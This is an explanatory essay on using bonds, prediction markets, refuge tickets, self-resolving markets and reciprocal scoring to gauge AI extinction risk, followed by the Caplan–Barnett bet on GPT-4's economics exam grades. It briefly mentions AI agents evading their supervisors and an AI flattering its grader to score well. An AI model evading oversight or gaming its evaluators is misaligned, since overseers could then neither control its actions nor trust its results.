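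The last column is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to refute the pessimists. Even if people with a tenth of the world's wealth thought doom within ten years was 90% likely, the rate would be only about 3%. The real effect would probably be smaller, since less worried investors would buy the bonds that pessimists sold. AI pessimists own far less than a tenth of the world's wealth, so the rate is very weak evidence of whether they are sincere. How much it shows about whether they are right depends on how carefully everyone else has thought about the risk.

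Many bondholders may not have thought about AI extinction. In September 2026, the US Treasury tried to buy back up to $6 billion of long-term bonds but got too few offers. Kotok suspects the holders needed the bonds to match payments they had promised to make decades from now. A pension fund in that position has to plan for its members being alive, so it will keep its 30-year bonds whatever its managers think about AI.

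Interest rates could also stay low despite fear of extinction if people expect a disaster they might survive, such as losing their jobs to machines, and save more to prepare for it. In the standard formula, uncertainty about growth subtracts ½*σ*²*v* from the real rate, where *v* is the variance of growth. If *σ* is 2 and growth could easily turn out 10 points higher or lower than expected, this lowers the rate by 2 points, enough to cancel the effect of a 2% yearly risk of extinction. That is far more uncertainty than people normally face, and Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that model releases had increased it. But they measured changes around the releases, so investors could have been very uncertain all along.

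## Prediction markets on human extinction

Bond yields move with growth, inflation and government borrowing, so it is hard to detect any fear of extinction in them. A prediction market can be limited to extinction. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. The prices are usually good estimates of probability for elections or sports but close to useless for extinction, and several people have tried to design something better.

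### How a yes/no contract works

Suppose a market lets people bet on whether it will rain in London on Saturday. A Yes share pays $1 if it rains, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. One of each always pays $1 in total, so if Yes costs 30 cents, No should cost 70.

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain expects to get back 50 cents for every 30-cent Yes share, so she buys some, and the price rises. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance expects to get back 90 cents for every 70-cent No share, and buying those lowers the Yes price. The price settles where neither wants to buy more, so people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance.

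In a market that settles on Saturday, traders take care because they will soon find out who was right. Anyone who pushes the price to an unrealistic level loses money to people who know better.

The best-known markets on AI and extinction are on Manifold, a website whose users trade in a play currency called mana. According to *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of some of its markets, any user can open a market by writing a yes-or-no question and choosing its opening probability and closing date. The creator may also trade in the market and declares the result once the outcome is known. An automated market maker, a program that users can always trade with, sets the prices.

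Play money isn't the main problem with extinction markets. *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams, 2018) cites research in which play-money markets were as accurate as real-money ones on politics and sports.

### Why the price fails for extinction

A Yes share in human extinction has the same flaw as an ordinary bet on doom, because nobody would be left to spend the payout. Its owner could still profit by selling it earlier to someone more worried than she is. But then she is betting on how worried other traders will become, as a pessimist does when shorting bonds.

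A No share does pay, but slowly. Suppose Yes costs *y* dollars and everybody knows that extinction is impossible. A No share costs 1 − *y* and pays $1 after *T* years. If the buyer had invested the same money at a return of *r* a year, she would have (1 − *y*)(1 + *r*)^*T*. The No share beats this only if

*y* > 1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

If traders can earn 8% a year elsewhere, the Yes price in a four-year market can reach about 26 cents before buying No becomes the better investment. At a Yes price of 20 cents, a No share costs 80 cents and pays $1 after four years if humanity survives, a return of 5.7% a year. A trader who thinks 20% is far too high therefore has no financial reason to bet against it.

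| Yearly return elsewhere | One-year market | Four-year market | Ten-year market | Market ending in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | 18% | 76% |
| 5% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 97% |
| 8% | 7% | 26% | 54% | over 99% |

The table shows how high the price of Yes can go before buying No becomes worthwhile. Below that level, the price can be anything. It might stay at 20% if a few hundred pessimists buy Yes to make a point, or at zero if nobody does.

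These limits barely depend on the actual risk of extinction, because an investor's chance of surviving cancels out, as it did for Caplan in 2017. Yes could cost 5 cents whether the risk was zero or 60%. The risk matters only to someone who would otherwise spend the money now. If she thought there was a 10% chance of extinction within the four years, she wouldn't buy No until Yes cost about 34 cents.

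Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams mention Antweiler's suggestion for making long-running markets more attractive: the market maker could invest separately and compensate traders for the returns they miss. This would help with a question about the climate in 2060, but with extinction it would remove only the upper part of the price range. Traders would then profit from buying No at any Yes price above zero, so they would push that price to about zero whether or not the danger was real.

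### The prices on Manifold

James Dillard opened a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. In a copy of the page from June 2026, 814 people had traded in it and the price was 14%. Anyone who thinks this is far too high can buy No for 86 mana and collect 100 mana in 2100. That is a return of 16% over 73 years, or about 0.2% a year.

Another Manifold market covers extinction from any cause. It resolves to No if at least one biological human is alive anywhere on January 1, 2030. A user called jack pointed out that traders who bet on Yes could still collect their mana if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers, leaving no biological humans, and Manifold had survived.

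In about 2023, jack defended a price of 14% for that market against another trader who thought it much too high. He multiplied together five forecasts from Metaculus:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of general AI by the start of 2027;
- a 48% chance that superintelligence would follow within three years;
- a 50% chance that the change would go badly;
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would go on to kill 95%;
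- a 40% chance that humanity would then die out.

The result is 3.6%, about a quarter of the price he was defending. He thought the real figure was much higher because the five events tend to occur together, and told readers not to take the number too seriously.

He also noticed that this market's price was lower than that of a similar market about extinction by AI alone. The two prices can't both be correct probabilities, because AI can't be more likely to wipe out humanity than all causes combined. In an ordinary market, a trader could make an easy profit by buying the cheap contract and selling the expensive one. Here the profit would arrive in 2030 and might be smaller than she could make on other markets in the meantime, so the contradiction can last for years. jack blamed the common mistake of thinking a detailed story is more likely than a vague one. He added that the incentives that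 usually make prediction markets accurate work against accuracy on questions about extinction.

Forecasts on Metaculus are much lower. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) is slightly broader than Dillard's question, since it would resolve Yes even if a few thousand people survived. The 76 forecasters gave it a 2% chance, compared with 14% on Manifold.

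Metaculus users don't tie up any money, so they have no reason to leave a price too high. But if they want a good score in 2100, they have a reason to forecast too low. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter. If the firm will pay the adviser only after the quarter ends, she should report a probability of zero, because she gets no money if it goes bankrupt. A forecaster of extinction is in the same position. So the 14% may be too high and the 2% too low, and neither number is much help in explaining the gap between them.

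In a LessWrong discussion of doom markets that Ihor Kendiukhov created, one commenter called such markets "mana-weighted polls". The description is good because traders with more mana have more votes, and they use those votes to state an opinion, since they can't expect a reward for being right.

A market's creator could go further and promise to cancel and refund every trade shortly before the deadline. A pessimist could then buy Yes without losing her mana if the world survived. But an optimist would gain nothing by buying No, so nobody would profit from pushing down a price that was too high. Both changes should make Yes more expensive than in an ordinary market with the same deadline. The gap would show how much the fear of losing mana and the hope of winning it affect people's trades, but not which price was closer to the truth.

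Loans also change the incentives. Manifold has at times lent users back part of the mana in their positions without interest. If it lends back a fraction *L* of the price of a No share, only the rest is tied up, and the highest price Yes can reach becomes

1 − 1/(*L* + (1 − *L*)(1 + *r*)^*T*).

Over four years at 8% a year, lending traders back half their stake cuts the limit from 26% to 15%, and lending back 80% cuts it to 7%. Loans therefore bring the price closer to zero, which makes it more accurate only if the risk really is close to zero. They do little for a trader who expects extinction, because she can use the borrowed mana to trade in other markets but can't spend it on anything else before the end.

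### Tickets to a refuge

A payment that is still useful after a disaster would give people a reason to buy Yes. Hanson suggested tickets to refuges, which are shelters stocked to keep people alive through a catastrophe. An organization would build a refuge and sell tickets that admit the holder if disaster strikes in a certain period. People could then trade the tickets, and observers could watch the price.

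Suppose *q* is the chance of a disaster in that period, *h* is the chance that the refuge works and lets the holder in, and *V* is the sum she would pay to be saved. The ticket is worth about

*q* × *h* × *V*.

If *q* is 1%, *h* is 10% and *V* is $10 million, the ticket is worth $10,000. An observer can't work out *q* from the price alone, because *h* and *V* are also uncertain. But if *h* and *V* stay the same, a doubling of the price means traders think disaster has become twice as likely. Similarly, observers can compare the price of a 2031 ticket with the price of a 2030 ticket.

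Critics doubt that anyone would honor the refuge tickets, since guards might prefer their own families to a stranger who bought a ticket five years earlier. Hanson replies that a modest chance of getting in is enough, because only relative prices matter. That works as long as the chance stays steady, but a scandal at the refuge could halve the ticket price without any change in the danger.

A shelter might protect people from a pandemic or the aftermath of a nuclear war, but if Yudkowsky is right, a bunker would not stop a superintelligence that wanted the Earth's resources. For a trader who agrees with him, *h* is zero and the ticket is worthless, even if she is certain that disaster is coming. The price would therefore mostly reflect fear of disasters that people expect to survive.

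### Why optimists don't learn from the market

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risks, accepts that refuge tickets might solve the problem of collecting winnings. Many catastrophes would leave survivors or take some time to kill everyone, so a market might last long enough to pay. But he objects that a rational person who bets on extinction makes money only if the disaster happens. Until then, only people who overestimate the risk lose money.

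Suppose the true risk of disaster is 1% a year. A trader who behaves as if it were 5% pays too much for protection every year and gradually runs out of money. A trader who behaves as if it were zero buys none and has an 82% chance of going 20 years without a disaster. Both have misjudged the risk, but after two decades the second will probably be richer, more confident and more influential in the market.

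Armstrong suggests trading on near misses, which people survive and which happen repeatedly. His examples are a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological materials. A trader who always expects too few accidents would lose money often enough to notice.

A market like this could predict how often AI agents will evade their supervisors. Someone would still have to judge how often such an escape would end in extinction, because the market wouldn't measure that. Caplan and Yudkowsky disagree about how often it would happen.

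### Contracts on smaller disasters

Traders can also bet on disasters that would kill many people but leave survivors to settle the bets. The eight traders in the Manifold market *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* put 3% on this happening before 2030, 7% on it happening in the following five years, and 22% on it not happening by 2100.

With enough of these contracts, an analyst could estimate the chance of extinction by extrapolation. Suppose, for illustration, that traders gave a 10% chance to an AI disaster that killed at least a million people and a 2% chance to one that killed at least 100 million. A death toll 100 times higher is then one-fifth as likely. If that pattern continued up to eight billion deaths, the chance of extinction would be about 0.4%.

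Plagues and wars do follow patterns roughly like this, with many small ones for every huge one. Yudkowsky fears that AI disasters will not. He commented on the market that became Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, whose price was 5% with seven traders. He wrote that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone. The market could therefore pay out only in the much narrower case where AI killed about half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

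Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone before 2030, and a 1% chance that it kills more than 5% of people but leaves the market running. The chance of the event in the title is then 11%. But traders can win or lose only in the 90% of futures where somebody settles the market. Yes wins in one ninetieth of those, so a sensible trader would pay about 1.1 cents for a Yes share. Even if the contract works as designed, its price leaves out the 10% chance of extinction, which is ten elevenths of the total risk.

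The prices are also inconsistent with each other. The 5% price is for a disaster with at least 400 million deaths, while the 3% price is for one with at least a million. The second market requires that the AI's operators did not expect its actions, but that difference is unlikely to explain why the larger disaster has the higher price. Each market has only seven or eight traders, so neither price deserves much weight.

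As a different kind of substitute, Kendiukhov created markets on whether Yudkowsky will say he is more than 50% or more than 90% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. These markets can pay out while everyone is alive, and a trader who expects things to get worse quickly can profit from them. But they forecast Yudkowsky's opinions, which the people who most doubt his judgment have no reason to care about.

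### Asking the survivors

Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is a market on the result of a poll that its creator plans to hold in 2100 among philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any available superintelligences. Respondents would give the probability that people in 2023 should have assigned to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. They might decide that humanity had survived by luck. Seventeen traders had brought the price to 38%.

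Manifold's *If humanity survives this century, what beta will we retroactively assign* corrects for the bias that survivors will have because they know humanity survived. A panel of experts would describe the risk with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, alpha and beta. Here, alpha is like a count of past centuries that humanity survived, and beta is like a count of centuries that it didn't. The estimated chance of survival is alpha divided by the sum of the two. The market subtracts one from the panel's alpha because the panel will have seen one more survival than people in 2024 had.

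For example, if the panel's alpha was 3 and its beta was 2, its estimated chance of survival would be 3 out of 5, or 60%. Subtracting one from alpha gives 2 out of 4, or 50%. Traders bet on the two numbers in separate markets. Only three people had traded in the beta market, which stood at 2.2.

The correction removes only part of the bias. If there is an even chance that AI is easy to control and harmless, and an even chance that it is hard to control and has an 80% chance of killing everyone, the risk today is 40%. Humanity survives in 60% of possible futures, and in five out of six of those AI was easy to control. A panel that knows by then which kind of AI it was will usually answer that the risk was zero, and occasionally that it was 80%. The average answer is about 13%, which is the price a sensible trader should expect. Subtracting one from alpha barely changes the answer of a panel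 that is sure how dangerous AI was.

The 2023 version is better on this point because its question is which probability was correct to assign at the time. A fair-minded panel could answer 40% even after learning that AI was harmless. It is doubtful that people in 2100 could set aside what they knew, since historians already struggle to do so when they study the origins of wars. Traders would also have to wait more than 70 years to be paid. One trader asked what would happen if the market's creator had died by then.

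### Markets that settle themselves

With all these repairs, traders still have to wait for an event or a verdict. In a self-resolving market, the traders' own forecasts decide the payments, so it can close and pay everyone next month. The best-developed design is in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023).

Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and combines them with what she knows to give her own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. When it ends, the last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others are paid according to how much closer they moved the market's probability to the final forecast.

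Let *c* be the market's forecast before a person arrives, *f* her own forecast and *e* the final one. Her payment is proportional to

*e* ln(*f*/*c*) + (1 − *e*) ln((1 − *f*)/(1 − *c*)).

Suppose the market was at 10% when she arrived, and each unit of this score is worth $1,000.

| Her forecast | Payment if the final forecast is 25% | Payment if the final forecast is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $0 |
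| 20% | gains $85 | loses $37 |
| 25% | gains $92 | loses $72 |
| 60% | loses $160 | loses $551 |

The forecaster does best by giving the number she expects the last person to give, on average. Her answer is useful, and not just a guess at fashion, because the last person will have seen her forecast and everyone else's, including many that haven't been made yet, and so should be better informed than she is. If she expects that person to give 30% on average, she should already believe 30% herself, so her best guess of the final forecast is her own honest estimate.

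Two people who agree on a confident forecast earn more than two who agree on an uncertain one, so a forecaster might exaggerate to pull the last person toward certainty. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by putting enough people between her and the last person. Each newcomer brings fresh information, which dilutes the effect of her exaggeration until it no longer increases her payment. The last few people get a flat fee because they are too close to the end for a payment based on the final forecast to give them a reason to report honestly.

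To pay an average of *n* people according to their forecasts and *k* people a flat fee, the designers set the chance of the market stopping after each forecast at 1/(*n* + *k*). If *n* is 100 and *k* is 20, the market stops after 120 people on average, and each person who arrives has about a 15% chance of getting only the flat fee.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that if *k* is large enough, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. In another equilibrium, everyone repeats the same number, but the payments are then zero because nobody improves on the previous forecast. The proof assumes that forecasters are perfectly rational, don't mind risk and know that the same is true of everyone else. It also assumes that they start from the same beliefs and differ only in the information they have received since.

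The assumptions about information matter most for AI doom. Each person's information must be independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome. It must also be worth at least a minimum amount, *δ*, on a scale from zero for useless information to nearly one for information that almost settles the question. The paper gives a formula for how many people must come between a forecaster and the reference to keep her influence on the final forecast below a chosen limit. If every possible piece of information has at least a 10% chance of appearing under either outcome, and the limit is one percentage point, the formula gives these results.

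| Minimum value of each person's information (*δ*) | People needed in between |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 538 |

People who argue about AI doom have mostly read the same essays and seen the same model releases. The hundredth forecaster may know almost nothing that the first ninety-nine didn't, in which case *δ* would be tiny and the market would need an enormous number of forecasters. If they were all repeating the same few arguments, the independence assumption would also fail, and no number of forecasters would guarantee honesty.

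The forecasters would also start from different beliefs. Grilo's estimate of a one-in-ten-million risk per year and the professor's 99% can't plausibly come from people who began with the same beliefs and then saw a few different pieces of news. A pessimist who expects the later forecasters to be skeptics would make more money by giving a skeptical answer.

A self-resolving market would work best if signs of danger accumulated slowly. An early pessimist could then expect later forecasters to adopt her view, and she would be paid while there was still time to spend the money. If AI can become lethal within days, as Yudkowsky has argued, the last forecaster would know little more than the first, and the closing price would reflect what people already believed.

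### Manipulation, and what happened in trials

In an ordinary market, other traders have a good reason to correct someone who pushes the price to a false level, because the event will eventually prove them right. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams warn that in a self-resolving market, where the event never proves anyone right, an informed trader may have to follow misinformed ones if enough of them move the price. They compare this danger to the economist John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, in which people try to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be.

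The random ending in Srinivasan and colleagues' design makes manipulation harder, but not impossible. If ten people in a crowd of 100 want the public to think that AI is safe, there is roughly a one-in-ten chance that one of them makes the final forecast. That person receives a flat fee, so lying doesn't reduce their pay. The paper recommends averaging several of the last forecasts, which limits the damage one person can do, but not an organized group. Large companies and committed campaigners would both like to influence forecasts of AI doom.

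Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams thought that most people would trade honestly anyway. Traders want to predict what the others will do, and the question is the only thing they are all sure to have in common, so they may simply answer it. To test this, they recruited six people in July 2017 and ran ten rounds, each time dividing the six at random between an ordinary market and a self-resolving one. Both groups estimated the proportion of black balls in a virtual urn and learned the color of a randomly drawn ball every minute. The ordinary market paid according to the real proportion, and the self-resolving market paid according to its own closing price. Neither group knew when trading would stop.

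The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with a typical error of 11 percentage points compared with 18 for the ordinary ones. Most of that difference comes from one round, when the ordinary market closed at 72% and the true figure was 28%. Without that round, both kinds had errors of about 12 points. In interviews two days later, four of the six could explain how the two kinds of payment differed. One of them had used the same strategy in both kinds of market because they didn't know what else to do.

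An experiment with six people and an urn is weak evidence, as the two researchers admit. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets: A Comparative Study* repeated the comparison in a larger experiment and found the two kinds of market practically equal in accuracy. Lehmann points out that a very low share of the participants passed a test of their understanding of the rules. Participants who didn't realize that the markets paid differently had no reason to behave differently in them.

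Slamka, Jank and Skiera (2012), in *Second-Generation Prediction Markets for Information Aggregation*, compared three kinds of self-resolving market, which pay traders without using the outcome. One paid the closing price at a random time, one the closing price at a fixed time, and one the average price over the whole market. All three did almost as well as an ordinary market, and trading looked similar except in the last few hours, when traders who care only about the closing price would be most tempted to push it. But the study had only 78 participants, and Lehmann calculates that the self-resolving markets did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Matching an ordinary market is weak evidence that these methods work if the traders in both were uninformed.

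People can also learn to cheat together. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues with a simpler system called peer prediction, which pays people when their reports match in certain ways. Over many rounds, the players learned that some dishonest combinations of reports paid more than the truth, and they settled on those. A group that received a fixed payment whatever they reported was more honest. This suggests that a badly designed reward can be worse than a fixed payment, though the result may not apply to difficult forecasts, because telling the truth took no effort in that game.

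None of these trials tested the design by Srinivasan and colleagues, with its single forecast per person and flat fees at the end, and none involved a question that anybody cared strongly about.

### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasting tournaments use a simpler method called reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021. The organizers divide the forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and ask both the same question. They then reward the members of each group according to how close their group's median answer is to the other group's.

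Forecasters can be paid for how well they predict the answers of another skilled group. The hope is that if the two groups can't coordinate in advance, both will settle on the truth, because it is the only reference point they share. A forecaster who copied the obvious answer would lose if the other group had thought harder. As in a self-resolving market, forecasters can be paid long before the event. For this reason, the organizers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters about the chance of human extinction, had forecasters predict one another's answers.

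In the main test, which Lehmann reviews, Karger and colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online and randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of payment. The first group got a fixed sum, the second was paid for accuracy against the real outcome, and the third was paid for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first and slightly less accurate than the second, though the latter difference was small enough to be chance. The third group also spent as much time and looked at as many sources as the second.

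This is the strongest evidence for any method described here, but the test differed from the proposal. It asked participants to predict the forecasts of superforecasters who were paid for accuracy against real events, so participants had good reason to expect those forecasts to be close to the truth. On extinction, neither group can be scored against an outcome, and each may expect the other to say whatever sounds respectable.

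In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters estimated how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, each trying to predict the other's median. Their estimates were fairly similar. Nobody could observe the effects of policies that governments didn't choose, so there was no way to tell whether the teams were both right or had made the same mistake.

Rewards for agreement also discourage people from revealing what only they know. In Lehmann's example, two players earn money if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species. Using medians reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A pessimist who puts the chance of doom at 50% but expects the other group's median to be near 1% earns most by helping her own group reach 1%. The organizers can ask her separately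 what she believes, but they can't reward her for being right.

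## Caplan's bet that AI would fail his economics exams

Bets on what AI can do avoid most of these problems, because someone can test the AI and both sides expect to be alive for the result. Caplan's best-known bet of this kind began in late 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Cowen was sending Caplan many emails praising it, and Tabarrok told him that AI could already beat most of their economics students. Caplan doubted this and decided to test it with an exam.

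### A D in labor economics

On January 9, 2023, Caplan reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D* how ChatGPT did on the midterm from his fall 2022 labor economics course. He already had an answer key and a grading curve for the exam. Six questions, worth 10 points each, asked whether a statement was true or false and why, with two points for the right answer and up to eight for the explanation. Two longer questions were worth 20 points each. An A started at 60 points, a B at 45, a C at 35 and a D at 25.

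He had predicted a C−, which he normally gives to students who repeat a relevant slogan without understanding much. ChatGPT scored 31, a D.

One of the longer questions shows what went wrong. Students had to show with numbers how Mexican immigration makes American workers more productive, given that in an hour an American can make 7 units of steel or 3 meals, and a Mexican can make 1 unit of steel or 2 meals. In Caplan's answer, an American who spent an hour on each job switches to two hours of steel and makes 14 units. If a unit of steel trades for a meal, he can buy the 3 meals he used to cook and still have 4 more units of steel than before.

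ChatGPT's answer was that Americans should specialize in steel because they make more of it per hour than Mexicans do. But Americans also cook more meals per hour, so by that reasoning they should make both. They should specialize in steel because an American gives up less than half a meal for each unit of it, while a Mexican gives up two meals. Economists call this comparative advantage, and students often confuse it with simply being better at something. Caplan gave the answer 7 out of 20.

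ChatGPT got no points on a question asking whether car mechanics' wages would definitely rise if the government started licensing them and their work got no better. Caplan's answer is yes, because licensing reduces the number of mechanics. ChatGPT answered no, with the explanation that licensing might increase the number.

Caplan concluded that the program did a fine job of imitating a very weak student. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that this was like meeting a horse that plays chess and calling it unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Caplan agreed that a D was impressive in some sense, but said he couldn't get excited about it for now.

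### Base rates and the terms of the bet

Matthew Barnett was surprised that Caplan was so unmoved by a D. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett explains that ten years earlier, computer programs usually couldn't give a coherent answer to an economics question, let alone a correct one. He thought the speed of improvement mattered more than the grade, and challenged Caplan to a bet.

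Caplan accepted the bet because of base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. He put the share of technologies that disappoint at 95%, which makes the odds 19 to 1 against any particular one, and he thought the excitement about AI looked more like mass hysteria than a sensible reaction. One of his readers objected that anyone who follows this rule will always predict failure and be right at least 95% of the time, but will miss every world-changing technology until it is too obvious to ignore.

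That is true of someone who never looks beyond the base rate, but the base rate should only be a starting point. If evidence is 19 times as likely to appear when a technology will deliver as when it won't, it changes odds of 19 to 1 against the technology to even odds. Caplan and Barnett disagreed about whether ten years of progress, ending in a D, was evidence that strong.

Under the terms, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choosing by January 30, 2029. The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it on the same scale as his students. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise, Caplan wins $500.

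If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok or another economist whom both men accept. The judge can't raise a grade, but can throw out the exam and replace it with the preceding midterm. If the judge throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back. Tabarrok was a favorable choice for Barnett, since Tabarrok's confidence in AI had helped provoke the first test.

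### Why the believer in AI paid first

Barnett paid Caplan his $500 in January 2023. In the bets on doom, Caplan paid first, for a different reason.

Unlike a pessimist betting on doom, Caplan could have waited until 2029 for Barnett's $500, because the money would still have been useful to him whichever of them was right. Paying in advance protects him only if Barnett loses and then can't or won't pay. The death clause also protects Caplan, because his side keeps the $500 if either man dies or becomes incapacitated.

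Barnett has no such security and must trust Caplan to pay, though Caplan has published an oath about betting and would find it very embarrassing to default.

Barnett also gives up whatever he could have earned on his deposit. The terms reportedly already allow for expected inflation, but it is unclear how, or whether Barnett would get his own $500 back along with Caplan's if he won. He presumably would, since otherwise he would gain nothing by winning. He therefore paid $500 in 2023 for a chance of $1,000 in 2029. If he could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, before adjusting for inflation, his $500 would have grown to $670, so the bet was worth taking only if he thought he had at least a 67% chance of winning.

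Caplan could use the money in the meantime, so at the same interest rate he should have accepted if he thought Barnett had less than a 67% chance of winning. Each man's acceptance is therefore some evidence of what he believed, whereas in the bet with Yudkowsky that was true of at most one side.

### GPT-4 gets an A, twice

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Barnett gave it the labor economics exam, tried hard to copy Caplan's nitpicky grading, and gave it 66 out of 100. Collin Gray, who reads Caplan's blog, ran the exam again for Caplan. Caplan gave these answers 73 in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, less than three months after the previous model's D. That score would have been the fourth-highest in the class.

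| Question | ChatGPT, marked by Caplan | GPT-4, marked by Caplan | GPT-4 (separate attempt), marked by Barnett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackouts and the demand for labor (10) | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Paul Krugman on productivity and jobs (10) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Licensing car mechanics (10) | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Steven Landsburg on immigration (10) | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Credit markets and staying in school (10) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
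| IQ and the return to college (10) | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Inflation and the minimum wage (20) | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| Steel, meals and immigration (20) | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| **Total (100)** | **31** | **73** | **66** |

Caplan knew he was marking an AI's answers, and he admitted that a skeptic could accuse him of bias. But he had bet $500 on low marks and still gave an A. Barnett, who had bet $500 on high marks, gave seven points fewer, though to a different set of answers. Both men marked against their own interest, which makes the A fairly believable.

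GPT-4's answers to individual questions also differed a lot between the two attempts. On the question about credit markets, it answered "true" for Barnett and "false" for Caplan. A model that averages an A can therefore still score lower on a single attempt, and the bet allows only one.

Caplan gave GPT-4 perfect scores on two questions, both about what Krugman and Landsburg had argued, which suits a program trained on an enormous amount of text. One of Caplan's readers calculated that if GPT-4 had scored only its average for the other true-or-false questions on those two, its total would have been 63.5, barely enough for an A.

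GPT-4 also did badly on the question about licensing mechanics. It answered that wages need not rise, because customers may not want to pay more for work of the same quality. Caplan took this as a failure to apply basic supply and demand. A reader of Barnett's blog blamed the word "definitely" in the question, since an easy license might not reduce the number of mechanics. I agree with the reader, and an AI that gets an A despite a few disputable markdowns probably deserves the grade.

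### Had the exam leaked?

Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, where he had posted the whole exam and its answer key in January. Friends who knew the field assured him that there was no new training data.

GPT-4's answers are also evidence against a leak. Caplan had published "true" as the correct answer to the questions on mechanics and credit markets, but GPT-4 answered "false" to both. It would probably not have made those mistakes with access to the answer key.

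He then ran a better test, using the midterm from a course on economic problems and public policies that he was teaching for the first time that spring and had never set an exam for. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan (2023) reported on April 3 that GPT-4 had scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. An A started at 50. He wrote that, like doubting Thomas, he had now checked the evidence for himself.

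The first question was about a pandemic. Doing nothing would lead to the loss of a million years of life, while decisive action would cut the loss to 200,000 but reduce everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. How large must the population be before the action does more harm than good? The action saves 800,000 years of life, and the lower quality of life is equivalent to each person losing a hundredth of a year, so the answer is 80 million people. GPT-4 got that right and earned full marks.

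GPT-4's lowest mark, 10 out of 15, was on a question about whether people who want to do the most good with their money should fund a universal basic income or an experiment with one. It answered that an experiment could produce valuable evidence. Caplan took off points partly because it missed what he considered the real purpose of an experiment, which was to convince supporters that the policy is a mistake. One reader complained that he was penalizing disagreement with his politics. Another wondered whether the next generation of AI would try to do well on tests by working out how to flatter the grader.

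GPT-4 couldn't have copied the answer key to the new exam, but it may have read Caplan's other work, and one of the questions was about an essay from one of his books. Students could read the essay too, so this hardly counts as cheating.

### How much depends on whose exam it is

That spring, other economists found that ChatGPT did far better than a D. Geerling, Mateer and colleagues gave it a standard American test of introductory economics for their 2023 paper, *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics*. ChatGPT scored in the 91st percentile for microeconomics and the 99th for macroeconomics, compared with students finishing an introductory course.

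Landsburg, the economist whose views on immigration Caplan had asked about, tested ChatGPT on nine questions from his recent final exams for second-year students at the University of Rochester. *ChatGPT fails economics* (2023) records his surprise that it got nothing right. According to his follow-up post, *GPT-4 Fails Economics*, a reader then tried the same questions on GPT-4, which scored 4 points out of 90 in the same week that it came top of Caplan's class.

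This matters because the bet covers the six most recent midterms Caplan has given by the day of the test, and he will have written most of them after seeing what AI can do. He could make them as hard as Landsburg's, but that alone wouldn't help him. He has to grade the AI on the same scale as his students, and on a harder exam he would have to lower the mark needed for an A unless he wanted to fail most of the class.

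To beat the AI without failing his students, Caplan would need questions that are harder only for the AI, such as ones about what he said in a lecture. Barnett could then ask Tabarrok to throw out the exam. Caplan has given no sign of wanting to win this way.

### From an 11% chance to almost 90%

After GPT-4 earned its first A, Caplan said he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026 and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. These expectations can be converted into a probability that Barnett would win.

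Suppose the AI has a chance *a* of getting an A on any one exam, and the exams are independent of each other. It can get exactly five A's in six ways, one for each exam it might miss, so Barnett's chance of winning is

6*a*⁵(1 − *a*) + *a*⁶.

If *a* is one half, each of the 64 possible sequences of A's and B's is equally likely. Six of them contain exactly five A's and one contains six, so Barnett's chance of winning is 7/64, or 11%. At those odds, an even bet for $500 would be worth about $390 to Caplan, before counting any interest on Barnett's deposit.

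| Chance of an A on each exam | Chance that Barnett wins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

The requirement of five A's out of six is strict. Barnett would probably lose even if an AI could get an A on 70% of Caplan's exams. He needed a 67% chance of winning for the bet to be worthwhile, so he had to expect AI to get an A about 80% of the time, although it had just got a D.

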